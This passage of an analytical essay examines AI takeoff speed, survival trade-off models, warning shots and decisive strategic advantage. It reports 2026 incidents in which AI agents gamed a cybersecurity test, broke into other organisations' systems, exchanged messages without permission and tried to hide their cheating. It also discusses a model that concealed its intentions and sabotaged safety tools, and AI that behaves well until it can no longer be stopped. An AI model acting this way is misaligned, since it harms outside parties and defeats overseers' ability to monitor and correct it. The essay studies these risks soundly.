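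Finally, an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one and so weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another.

Only some of this danger comes from speed. A shorter takeoff leaves less time to prepare, almost by definition, but loss of oversight comes mainly from automation. A laboratory that handed its research over to AI across ten years could lose its human experts as thoroughly as one that did so in six months, perhaps more so, since fewer of its staff would remember how to do the work. Speed makes the loss of oversight worse by giving reviewers less time for each change.

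The paper also mentions reasons for hope. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. AI could speed up safety research, and the need for physical experiments could slow new technology even after superintelligence exists.

The schedule might be tight, according to a calculation in the paper that uses the feedback model described earlier. The calculation uses estimates by the researchers Ho and Whitfill that average 1.40 for λ (the returns to extra researchers) and 1.01 for β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). If AI did all the research, each doubling in the quality of AI software would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, AI would achieve in about five weeks what takes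 a year at today's pace.

Those 17 months are spread unevenly across the doublings. The first two take almost eight months in total and the last three take about two months, so people would have the most time with the systems that least need watching.

The estimates are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill studied three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% interval includes values at which progress would slow down instead of exploding. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which may have made software research look more productive than it would be without that growth. Omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training, could instead make the estimates too low.

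### A toy model of the trade-off

A slower takeoff can reduce risk by giving people more time, but it also gives them longer to misuse AI or go to war over it, so the slowest takeoff is not necessarily the best. A small model with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine.

Suppose AI reaches superintelligence in ten steps of equal length, and developers spend t months on each. Each step carries a risk of catastrophe of 0.2 × exp(−t/3). A step taken with no preparation has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. One month of study lowers this to about 14%, three months to 7% and six months to 3%. Every month of the takeoff also carries a separate 1% risk from misuse or conflict. The chance of surviving the whole takeoff is then:

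(1 − 0.2 × exp(−t/3))^10 × 0.99^(10t)

The chance of survival is about 19% if takeoff lasts 10 months, 42% if it lasts 60 and 29% if it lasts 120, with a peak at about 58 months. In a shorter takeoff, developers rush steps that a little more study would have made much safer. They have little left to learn from a longer one. Once they spend a year on each step, the risk from a step is below 0.4%, while each extra year of waiting removes about 11% of the remaining chance of survival.

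The peak depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | 10 months | 60 months | 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19% | 42% | 29% |
| Time teaches nothing, so each step always carries a 20% risk | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Learning is four times slower | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| No risk from misuse or conflict | 21% | 76% | 96% |
| The 1% monthly risk lasts ten years, however short the takeoff | 6% | 23% | 29% |

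If people learn nothing from the extra time, a longer takeoff only adds danger, so the fastest takeoff is the safest. If they learn slowly, the length of takeoff hardly matters. If there is no risk from misuse or conflict, a longer takeoff is always better.

The last row shows an easily overlooked assumption of the original model, that reaching superintelligence ends the monthly risk. This may seem reasonable to someone who expects a well-aligned superintelligence to prevent wars and stop terrorists. If the risk continues afterwards, hurrying doesn't avoid it, and the peak disappears. Much of the case against a very long takeoff therefore depends on superintelligence making the world safe from other dangers.

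The best takeoff length and the chance of survival also depend on the monthly risk. At 0.2% a month, the best length is about 105 months, with a 76% chance of survival, compared with about 26 months and a 19% chance at 3% a month. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the model can't be used to determine how long a takeoff should be.

The model also assumes that every step takes equally long, but in an intelligence explosion each step is shorter than the last. This can change the risk considerably even if the takeoff's total length stays the same. If each step of a 60-month takeoff takes 76% as long as the one before, the chance of survival falls from 42% to 31%, because the early steps have more time than they need and the last has only about 40 days.

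### The first attempt that matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that extra years would teach people what they most need to know. They argue that while AI is too weak to take over, people can survive its failures and study them. Once an AI can take over, nobody will be able to learn from the mistake if its alignment fails. Developers therefore have to rely on methods they have tested only on systems that could not take over.

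Smooth progress doesn't remove the problem. A comment in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts failures you can learn from with a situation where "failure kills the observer". However gradual the shift from one to the other, lessons learned before it have to hold afterward. Suppose an AI has behaved well for five years because people would have caught any misbehavior. Watching it for another five years under the same conditions would reveal very little about what it would do if nobody could stop it.

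*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends the argument with examples from engineering. NASA's Mars Observer probe cost $813 million, and almost eight years passed between its approval and its launch. It fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve during the eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had plenty of time, but they lacked a trial under the conditions that caused the failure.

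*AGI Ruin*, an earlier statement of the argument, complains that there is no textbook from the future listing the simple methods that really work. Its example is the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile mathematical function that most builders of neural networks used for decades before researchers found that a very simple one worked much better. People missed an easy answer for a long time, but they eventually found it because they could keep trying. Yudkowsky's case against relying on extra time therefore also needs the claim that nobody can run the relevant trials for alignment.

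Suppose that, in the toy model, people can learn to take the first nine steps safely, but the final step carries a 90% risk no matter how long they prepare. Survival is then about 2% for a 10-month takeoff, 4% for 60 months and 3% for 120. The best length is still around five years, but extending the takeoff from 10 months to five years improves survival by only two percentage points. Someone with these beliefs could agree that a slower takeoff is safer and still think the difference hardly matters.

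The critics mostly accept that there will be a first critical attempt. *Irretrievability* quotes Christiano's reply that Yudkowsky conflates needing alignment to work the first time it really matters with being unable to learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks people can learn a lot from them. The researcher Sam Marks adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers several chances to find and correct the tendency.

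In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do this by practising in safer settings that are similar enough to the dangerous one. Two months before the first landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface. The disagreement is largely about whether AI developers can find an equally good rehearsal. One candidate is a test in which an AI wrongly believes that it has a real opportunity to take over, but a capable AI might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

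The two sides also disagree about how hard it is to align superintelligence. In an August 2026 debate, which gustaf transcribes in *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that today's institutions, or anything close to them, could not do it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, extra years would help mainly by giving people time to build much better institutions.

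### Evidence that could separate the two views

The most direct test would be for a developer to take an alignment method that works on one model and apply it, unchanged, to the next three generations of more capable models. A success rate that went from 95% to 94% and then 93% would support Christiano's view that lessons carry over, while a fall from 95% to 90% and then 60% would support Yudkowsky's view.

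Good results would be weaker evidence than bad ones because all these models would still be too weak to take over, so success would be consistent with both views. Suppose an optimist, who expects lessons to carry over, gives the method a 90% chance of surviving three generations, and a pessimist, who expects them to stop carrying over at the critical point, gives it 60%. Success would then shift the odds in the optimist's favour by a factor of only 1.5, while failure would shift them in the pessimist's favour by a factor of four.

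Marks's suggestion is easier to check. If he is right, investigators should keep catching clumsy deception well before any AI becomes skilled at it. The Hugging Face incident fits this prediction, since the agents tried to tamper with their records and investigators found out. But the argument for more time also requires developers to fix faults caught early in a way that lasts. If they train AI not to tamper with records and later models only tamper less visibly, developers will wrongly believe they have fixed the problem.

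Some findings would count against a longer interval on either view. For example, if researchers kept producing papers but each new generation of AI was harder to oversee than the last, the extra time would not be reducing the risk. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recent generations have become harder to oversee.

### Does takeoff speed explain the disagreement about risk?

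On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra claims that takeoff speed "underlies a huge range of disagreements" and has always been central to the argument over AI risk. She gives three examples. Whether the first country to develop AGI could dominate all the others depends on whether a six-month lead in AI means a lead of centuries in weapons. Whether misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct depends on whether it could easily invent both a plague and the machines it would need to survive without people. And slowing down looks more attractive if it gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they face the technology of 2200.

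If she is right, people who disagree about risk should usually disagree about takeoff speed too, and settling the question of speed should narrow their disagreement about risk. Three pieces of evidence bear on this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 forecasters and experts in April and May 2023. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and could summarise one another's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding probably wasn't what caused the gap. The researchers also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds, but the events they examined explained little of the gap. Rosenberg (2025) later presented the work in a journal article, *Belief updating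 in AI-risk debates*, as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

This is awkward for Cotra, because someone who expects a fast takeoff soon should also expect to see unusual things before 2030. But the groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm, such as a major decline in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' concern about this longer period. The thousand-year question covers more kinds of harm, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that much of the dispute was about when serious harm would come. That could reflect beliefs about takeoff speed or about timelines. The study also predates most of the recent progress in AI, so its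 participants might answer differently today.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found the underlying points where each pair conflicted. About 40% of these points were claims about cause and effect, about 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned current facts, and only 11% concerned values. So most of the disagreement was about how AI will develop and behave, and takeoff speed is a question of that kind.

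The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues found three underlying conflicts between them. The first was over whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four further disagreements followed from it. The second was over whether well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable. The third was over whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that nobody can undo. Speed matters a great deal in this dispute, but agreeing about it would not settle whether people could recover from a failure.

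Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated. The forecasts category also includes timelines and all other predictions about the future, so the 26% doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is about takeoff speed.

The most recent evidence is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they agreed more than he had expected. They differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which Kokotajlo put above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat humans, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice.

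Invented figures can illustrate how these two disagreements interact. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion at 55% and Erdil puts it at 20%. Suppose also that Kokotajlo thinks an explosion would end in catastrophe 80% of the time, while Erdil, who expects AI to be kinder, thinks 20%. If both see a 10% risk of catastrophe without an explosion, Kokotajlo's estimate of the total risk is 48.5% and Erdil's is 12%.

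If Kokotajlo adopted only Erdil's view of speed, his estimate would fall to 24%, closing about two-thirds of the gap between them. If he instead adopted Erdil's view of how AI would treat people first, his estimate would fall to 15.5%. Agreeing about speed as well would then close only the last tenth of the gap. The effects of the two beliefs multiply, so the share of the disagreement due to speed depends on which belief changes first. Cotra's claim fits people who agree that a very powerful AI would probably be dangerous but disagree about how soon one could follow AGI. It fits much less well when people disagree about whether such an AI would be dangerous at all.

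Better data may not settle even the narrower question of speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that experts who disagree about the automation of AI research also make different assumptions about how that research works. They could therefore draw different conclusions from the same figures. Someone who thinks computing power limits progress might attribute a year of rapid gains to new data centres, while someone who thinks researchers are the limit might see the start of an intelligence explosion.

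## Whether a slower takeoff brings useful warnings

A warning shot is a visible, survivable incident that shows a danger before it becomes catastrophic. Many people who prefer a slow takeoff hope it would bring warning shots that persuade companies and governments to act. Early writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, mostly expected none, because they thought AI would go from seeming fine to being unstoppable very quickly. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption looks weaker now that takeoff seems slower and AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven.

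A warning reduces risk only if it leads to a correction, which takes five steps:

1. A dangerous tendency appears in a system too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. The tendency causes an incident that people notice.
3. People correctly understand what went wrong.
4. They act in time.
5. Their correction also works on stronger systems.

A slower takeoff mostly helps by giving people more time to notice problems, understand them and act. More people use weak AI systems in more places, so more failures happen in public, and investigators and legislators have longer to respond. But whether a harmful tendency appears early depends on how the AI works, as does whether a correction carries over to stronger systems. Extra time does give developers more chances to check whether it carries over.

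The invented figures below compare a takeoff of eight months with one of eight years. Each percentage is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Eight months | Eight years |
|---|---|---|
| The tendency appears early | 80% | 80% |
| It causes an incident that people notice | 50% | 90% |
| People understand the incident | 50% | 60% |
| They act in time | 20% | 60% |
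| The correction works on stronger systems | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 2% | 13% |

The longer takeoff makes a successful correction about six times as likely. It might also bring several incidents, and if people had three separate chances to notice, understand and act, the probability of a successful correction would rise to about 28%. But it could never exceed 40%, because extra time does not change the top and bottom rows. If the tendency had only a 10% chance of appearing early, the eight-year figure would fall to 1.6%, lower than the original eight-month figure.

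### Caution or complacency

The table assumes that people stay equally alert throughout a long takeoff. By 2020, AI risk researchers were asking whether years of living with weaker AI would make society more or less careful.

Nuclear power is a hopeful precedent because almost everyone accepts that reactors need elaborate safety measures. People might come to see AI the same way after a large but not global disaster like Chernobyl. This might also happen without a disaster if AI began to run systems such as electricity grids, whose operators already have high safety standards.

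A slower takeoff could at least as plausibly make people complacent. Each year that AI becomes more capable without causing a disaster makes the people who predicted one look more alarmist. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on AI, which makes it harder to scale back. When people have voluntarily given up a technology, they have usually done so because its harm was visible and continuing, or because they lost little by stopping.

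A slow takeoff may also lack an obvious moment to stop and check. Physicists calculated whether the first nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere, and investigated fears that CERN's particle collider could cause a catastrophe. In both cases, people examined one clearly dangerous step before taking it. If AI instead improves through hundreds of small upgrades, developers may not review any of them that thoroughly.

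People also stop checking systems they trust. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers by hand. A chess player will take a queen that a beginner leaves undefended, but will suspect a trap if a grandmaster does the same. If an AI system had been right for years and then began to make subtle errors, its users might not notice, or might assume that the system knew better. A slower takeoff could therefore make some incidents harder to spot, because it gives people more time to build this trust.

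Accidents don't always make people more careful. An alarming demonstration of what AI can do might instead convince investors and generals that they need more of it.

### Would governments act on a warning?

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argues from the response to COVID-19 that governments would respond badly even to a clear warning. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to treat the pandemic as a practice run by trying to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks. One of his tests was whether countries could agree to ban gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other microbes new abilities and can make them more dangerous.

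A global ban on gain-of-function research should have been comparatively easy to achieve after COVID-19. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and no large industry depended on the research. Yet in 2022 Soares saw no sign that a ban was near. AI companies have far more money at stake, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. He concludes that anyone who relies on governments to respond to a warning has to explain why sensible advisers will have so much more influence next time.

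Commenters on his post reply that the pandemic is only one example. Governments took strong action after the September 11 attacks. They also prepared for the Y2K bug before it could do much harm, and the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme. One commenter suggests that how governments respond depends on whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm comes, whether officials have workable options and whether the events make a good political story.

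This is the best reply to Soares, because it helps predict which warnings will work. An AI system that broke into a finance ministry would probably prompt a faster response than one that gave slightly worse advice every year. A defender of Soares answers that AGI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, so even a response as good as the one to Y2K would not be enough. Nuclear weapons, for example, were easier to restrict because they did not make money for their builders.

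Time matters because political campaigns are slow. Another commenter says that American campaigners normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, citing an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices. Even in an eight-year takeoff, a campaign that long would succeed in time only if the incident that prompted it came near the start.

Companies can move faster than governments. Soares himself thinks one could defensibly argue that government support was never necessary, and one commenter suggests that a warning might lead the top labs to slow down without any new policy.

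### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, is the most prominent test of these arguments so far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on a very difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up. Nobody told them to attack another company. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

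OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Cotra helped investigate it for METR and discusses it in Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), which appeared under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

OpenAI missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating and using the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. They fixed what they had found and restarted the tests. Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own security alert, and OpenAI connected the two on July 20. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. When it tried them afterwards, it found that they would have alerted it more than a day before the break-in.

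About eight weeks passed between the first signs and the discovery of what had happened. If superintelligence followed AGI within ten weeks, the same delay would leave at most two weeks to respond.

Anthropic took even longer to find one of its own incidents. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

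Outside testers saw similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a UK AI Security Institute test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about less severe cases. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, and had worked around restrictions on data. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them, and that another false submission gave Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world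 impact".

### Reading the incidents correctly

People disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that no model had decided to break out. Someone had misconfigured the tests, so Claude had real internet access while its instructions described a simulation. That explains how Claude reached real systems, but not everything it did there. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. A developer who blamed only the misconfiguration would fix the network without correcting the model's behaviour.

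The July incident also gave people support for what they already believed, and the companies involved drew lessons that suited them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that powerful cybersecurity models could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that companies must solve AI safety openly, with broad access to AI for defenders. A longer takeoff would give people more time to settle such disputes, but it wouldn't remove the incentives behind them.

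*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* claims that earlier warnings failed because even experts could not agree at the time on what was happening. On this view, whether a warning works depends mostly on preparation. The paper's author was alarmed when computers began to converse fluently, but only because they had spent years working out what that would mean.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* requires less ambiguous evidence, such as an AI caught subverting security in a way that makes sense only if it is misaligned and trying to escape. The July incident falls somewhat short of that. The agents got past security and collaborated without permission, but largely to cheat on a test, so people could dismiss the incident as unusually elaborate cheating.

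### Which responses did the incidents cause?

Several responses have a documented link to the incidents:

- OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring. It gave the July incident as a reason and, separately, the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so the incident may not explain the whole response.
- METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July incident independently.
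- Anthropic ended live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) presents the restrictions as a consequence of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October.
- The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to report and correct such incidents immediately. Its statement explicitly responded to Anthropic's disclosure, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this the task force's first "action".

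The White House made its demand the same day Anthropic contacted the task force, but Curi and colleagues note that the statement set out no penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force held its first official meeting six days later. It commissioned a study of AI risk, including the control of models, but discussed no new laws or rules.

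Other responses followed the incidents, but no link has been documented. In early August, American officials and leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* describes a safety initiative by Nvidia and 36 other companies. The UK AI Security Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, probably because of its own incident.

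The White House accord of September 29 is harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also lists internal controls and oversight by company boards. The protections against unintended access closely fit the July incident. In October the task force also said that Anthropic's disclosure showed why President Trump had secured an agreement with the companies, but the disclosure can't have caused the accord, because it came later.

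American policy had also begun to change before July. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) traces the shift to two directives in early June. The incidents may have hastened or shaped an accord that officials would have wanted anyway.

Trump and the companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The accord's commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the incident did lead to the accord, the political response was fairly quick, but ten weeks is more than a quarter of an eight-month takeoff.

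The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of Soares's view, because minor, survivable incidents led companies to change their behavior within weeks. They don't refute his claim that governments will fail at the harder task of restraining development. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". None of the incidents did damage close to the scale of COVID-19, so they can't show how governments would respond to an AI disaster.

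Preparation can partly make up for a lack of time. OpenAI now expects staff to respond to the most severe kind of alert by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard, a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Measures like these could work in a fast takeoff because nobody has to negotiate them after the incident.

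Nobody yet knows whether the corrections will work on much stronger systems. OpenAI found that current models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic has greatly reduced harmful behaviour in an earlier test in which models resorted to blackmail, but its newer case studies include agents that altered records and hid changes to code. These could be old tendencies in a new form, or separate faults that researchers found because they looked in more places.

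### When a slow takeoff stays quiet

A slow takeoff could bring no warnings if misaligned systems behave well while they are weak. Suppose an AI has a goal its developers don't want it to have, and understands that they will retrain it if they find out. It has a reason to cooperate for as long as they can stop it, whether that is eight months or eight years, and people would see good behaviour in either case. The AI would need only a goal, an understanding of its situation and enough skill to plan ahead, not malice.

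Misaligned systems would still give warnings if they were bad at planning, misjudged their chances or concealed their aims clumsily. But developers could remove those systems and miss the careful ones. Imagine 100 misaligned systems, of which 80 are clumsy and 20 are careful. If tests catch 90% of the clumsy systems and 5% of the careful ones, 8 clumsy and 19 careful systems remain. Far fewer misaligned systems are left, but the careful share has risen from 20% to about 70%, so each is much less likely to give a warning.

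IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which an experimental Anthropic model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. Researchers discovered this, so the experiment shows that AI can try to conceal its aims, but not that it can succeed.

The agents in the July incident were not careful. According to Cotra, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent five days trying to hide their cheating from the test's scoring system, while exchanging about 70,000 messages that investigators could later read. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. The July incident fits Marks's prediction of early, clumsy deception, but it can't show how many systems have already concealed something well, because those cases would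 be missing from the evidence.

How reassuring a quiet period should be depends on whether a dangerous AI would have caused visible incidents during it. Suppose a new kind of AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If a dangerous one would have a 30% chance of causing a visible incident each year, five years without one should lower the estimate of danger from 50% to about 14%. If a dangerous one would cause no incidents until it could no longer be stopped, the estimate should stay at 50%. People therefore need separate evidence that a dangerous system would have shown visible signs before they treat quiet years as good news. Such evidence could come from tests in which researchers deliberately build AI with hidden aims and see whether other investigators can find them.

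## When a small lead becomes decisive power

A warning may come too late to act on, because a single developer or country may already be so far ahead that nobody else could stop it. Bostrom called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it uses them.

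Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff favours a single winner. The leader in a technology race is often a few months to a few years ahead of the runner-up. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before the runner-up begins, and will have a superintelligence while its rivals have at best roughly human-level AI. If takeoff lasts decades, many developers will be partway through it at once, and each will have time to copy the others. A takeoff of months or years could produce either a single winner or several competitors.

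### How speed stretches a lead

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one L months behind the other, and capability doubles every d months. The leader's capability doubles L/d times in L months, so the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival.

| Capability doubles every | Two-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Three months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |
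| Month | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

In an intelligence explosion, each doubling of capability also takes less time than the last, so a lead that stays the same in months keeps growing in capability. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. A developer with a six-month head start is about 2.7 times as capable as its rival when the rival starts, and about 43 times as capable eleven months later.

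The practical meaning of "64 times as capable" depends on the units. In effective compute, it is 1.8 orders of magnitude, about half the distance Davidson estimates between AI that can do 20% of the economy's tasks and AI that can do all of them. That is a large gap, but the leader may have no more ships, steel or soldiers than before. Turning better AI into better weapons takes factories, and Cotra's measure of physical progress would change little until they are running.

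The formula also treats the two developers as isolated. A rival that steals the leader's model could erase most of the lead overnight, and several followers could pool their computers and research.

A country whose nuclear warheads would survive a first strike can deter an attacker that has much better AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a dispute over whether AI could change this. Some analysts fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every warhead. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent may be quick to fire in a crisis.

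### Can a slow takeoff have a single winner?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a project with a small lead could gain the ability to take over the world even in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he claimed, a country thirty years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are common. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over, even in a slow takeoff, at 30% or more.

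In reply to a common objection, Kokotajlo argued that a single project can pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose 1,000 discoveries are public, the leader keeps 50 more secret, and ten rivals keep 20 each. The rivals have 200 secrets between them, four times as many as the leader, but each can use only its own. The leader works with 1,050 discoveries and each rival with 1,020. If discoveries help produce more discoveries, the gap widens.

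Leaks would narrow the lead, but Kokotajlo doubted that spying would speed up as much as technological progress. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose decisive power requires a lead of 1,500 discoveries. If the world makes 50 a year, that is a thirty-year lead, and a project three years ahead is 150 discoveries ahead. If progress then becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead is enough for decisive power, but the project's 150 extra discoveries now put it less than four months ahead.

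To stay three years ahead, the leader needs a hoard of secret discoveries ten times as large. It can build one if nearly all its progress comes from its own secret work, because its progress then speeds up three years before its rivals' does. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars at once, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

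The formula for the lead needs the same correction, because it assumes that L stays fixed while d shrinks. If the doubling time falls from twelve months to one and the lead falls from six months to two weeks, the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. A fast takeoff therefore turns a small lead into a large one only to the extent that rivals don't share the leader's acceleration. This would be the case if AI systems improved one another with secret methods inside one company's data centres, but not if the takeoff was based on published research and models that anyone can buy.

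Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano told him that a major country could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but did not think the same of a company. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that took over the United States government from within, through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than one that went to war with it.

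### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until every other economy is tiny beside its own. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, explores how this could happen in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, and two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. AGI and robots could together change this by letting a country spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback.

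Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and k is set so that the larger bloc's output would become infinite after ten years. The larger bloc's share rises to 67% after five years, 86% after nine, and 98% about five weeks before the ten years are up. Real growth would hit physical limits before output became infinite, so how unequal the blocs became would depend on how much output had grown by then.

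A leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise all other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought suggests that a lead in AI could raise this to about 70%, if the country's share grew as much as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

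The leader might also have to cut off trade, which would hurt its economy, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But even if output fell by two-thirds, an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years.

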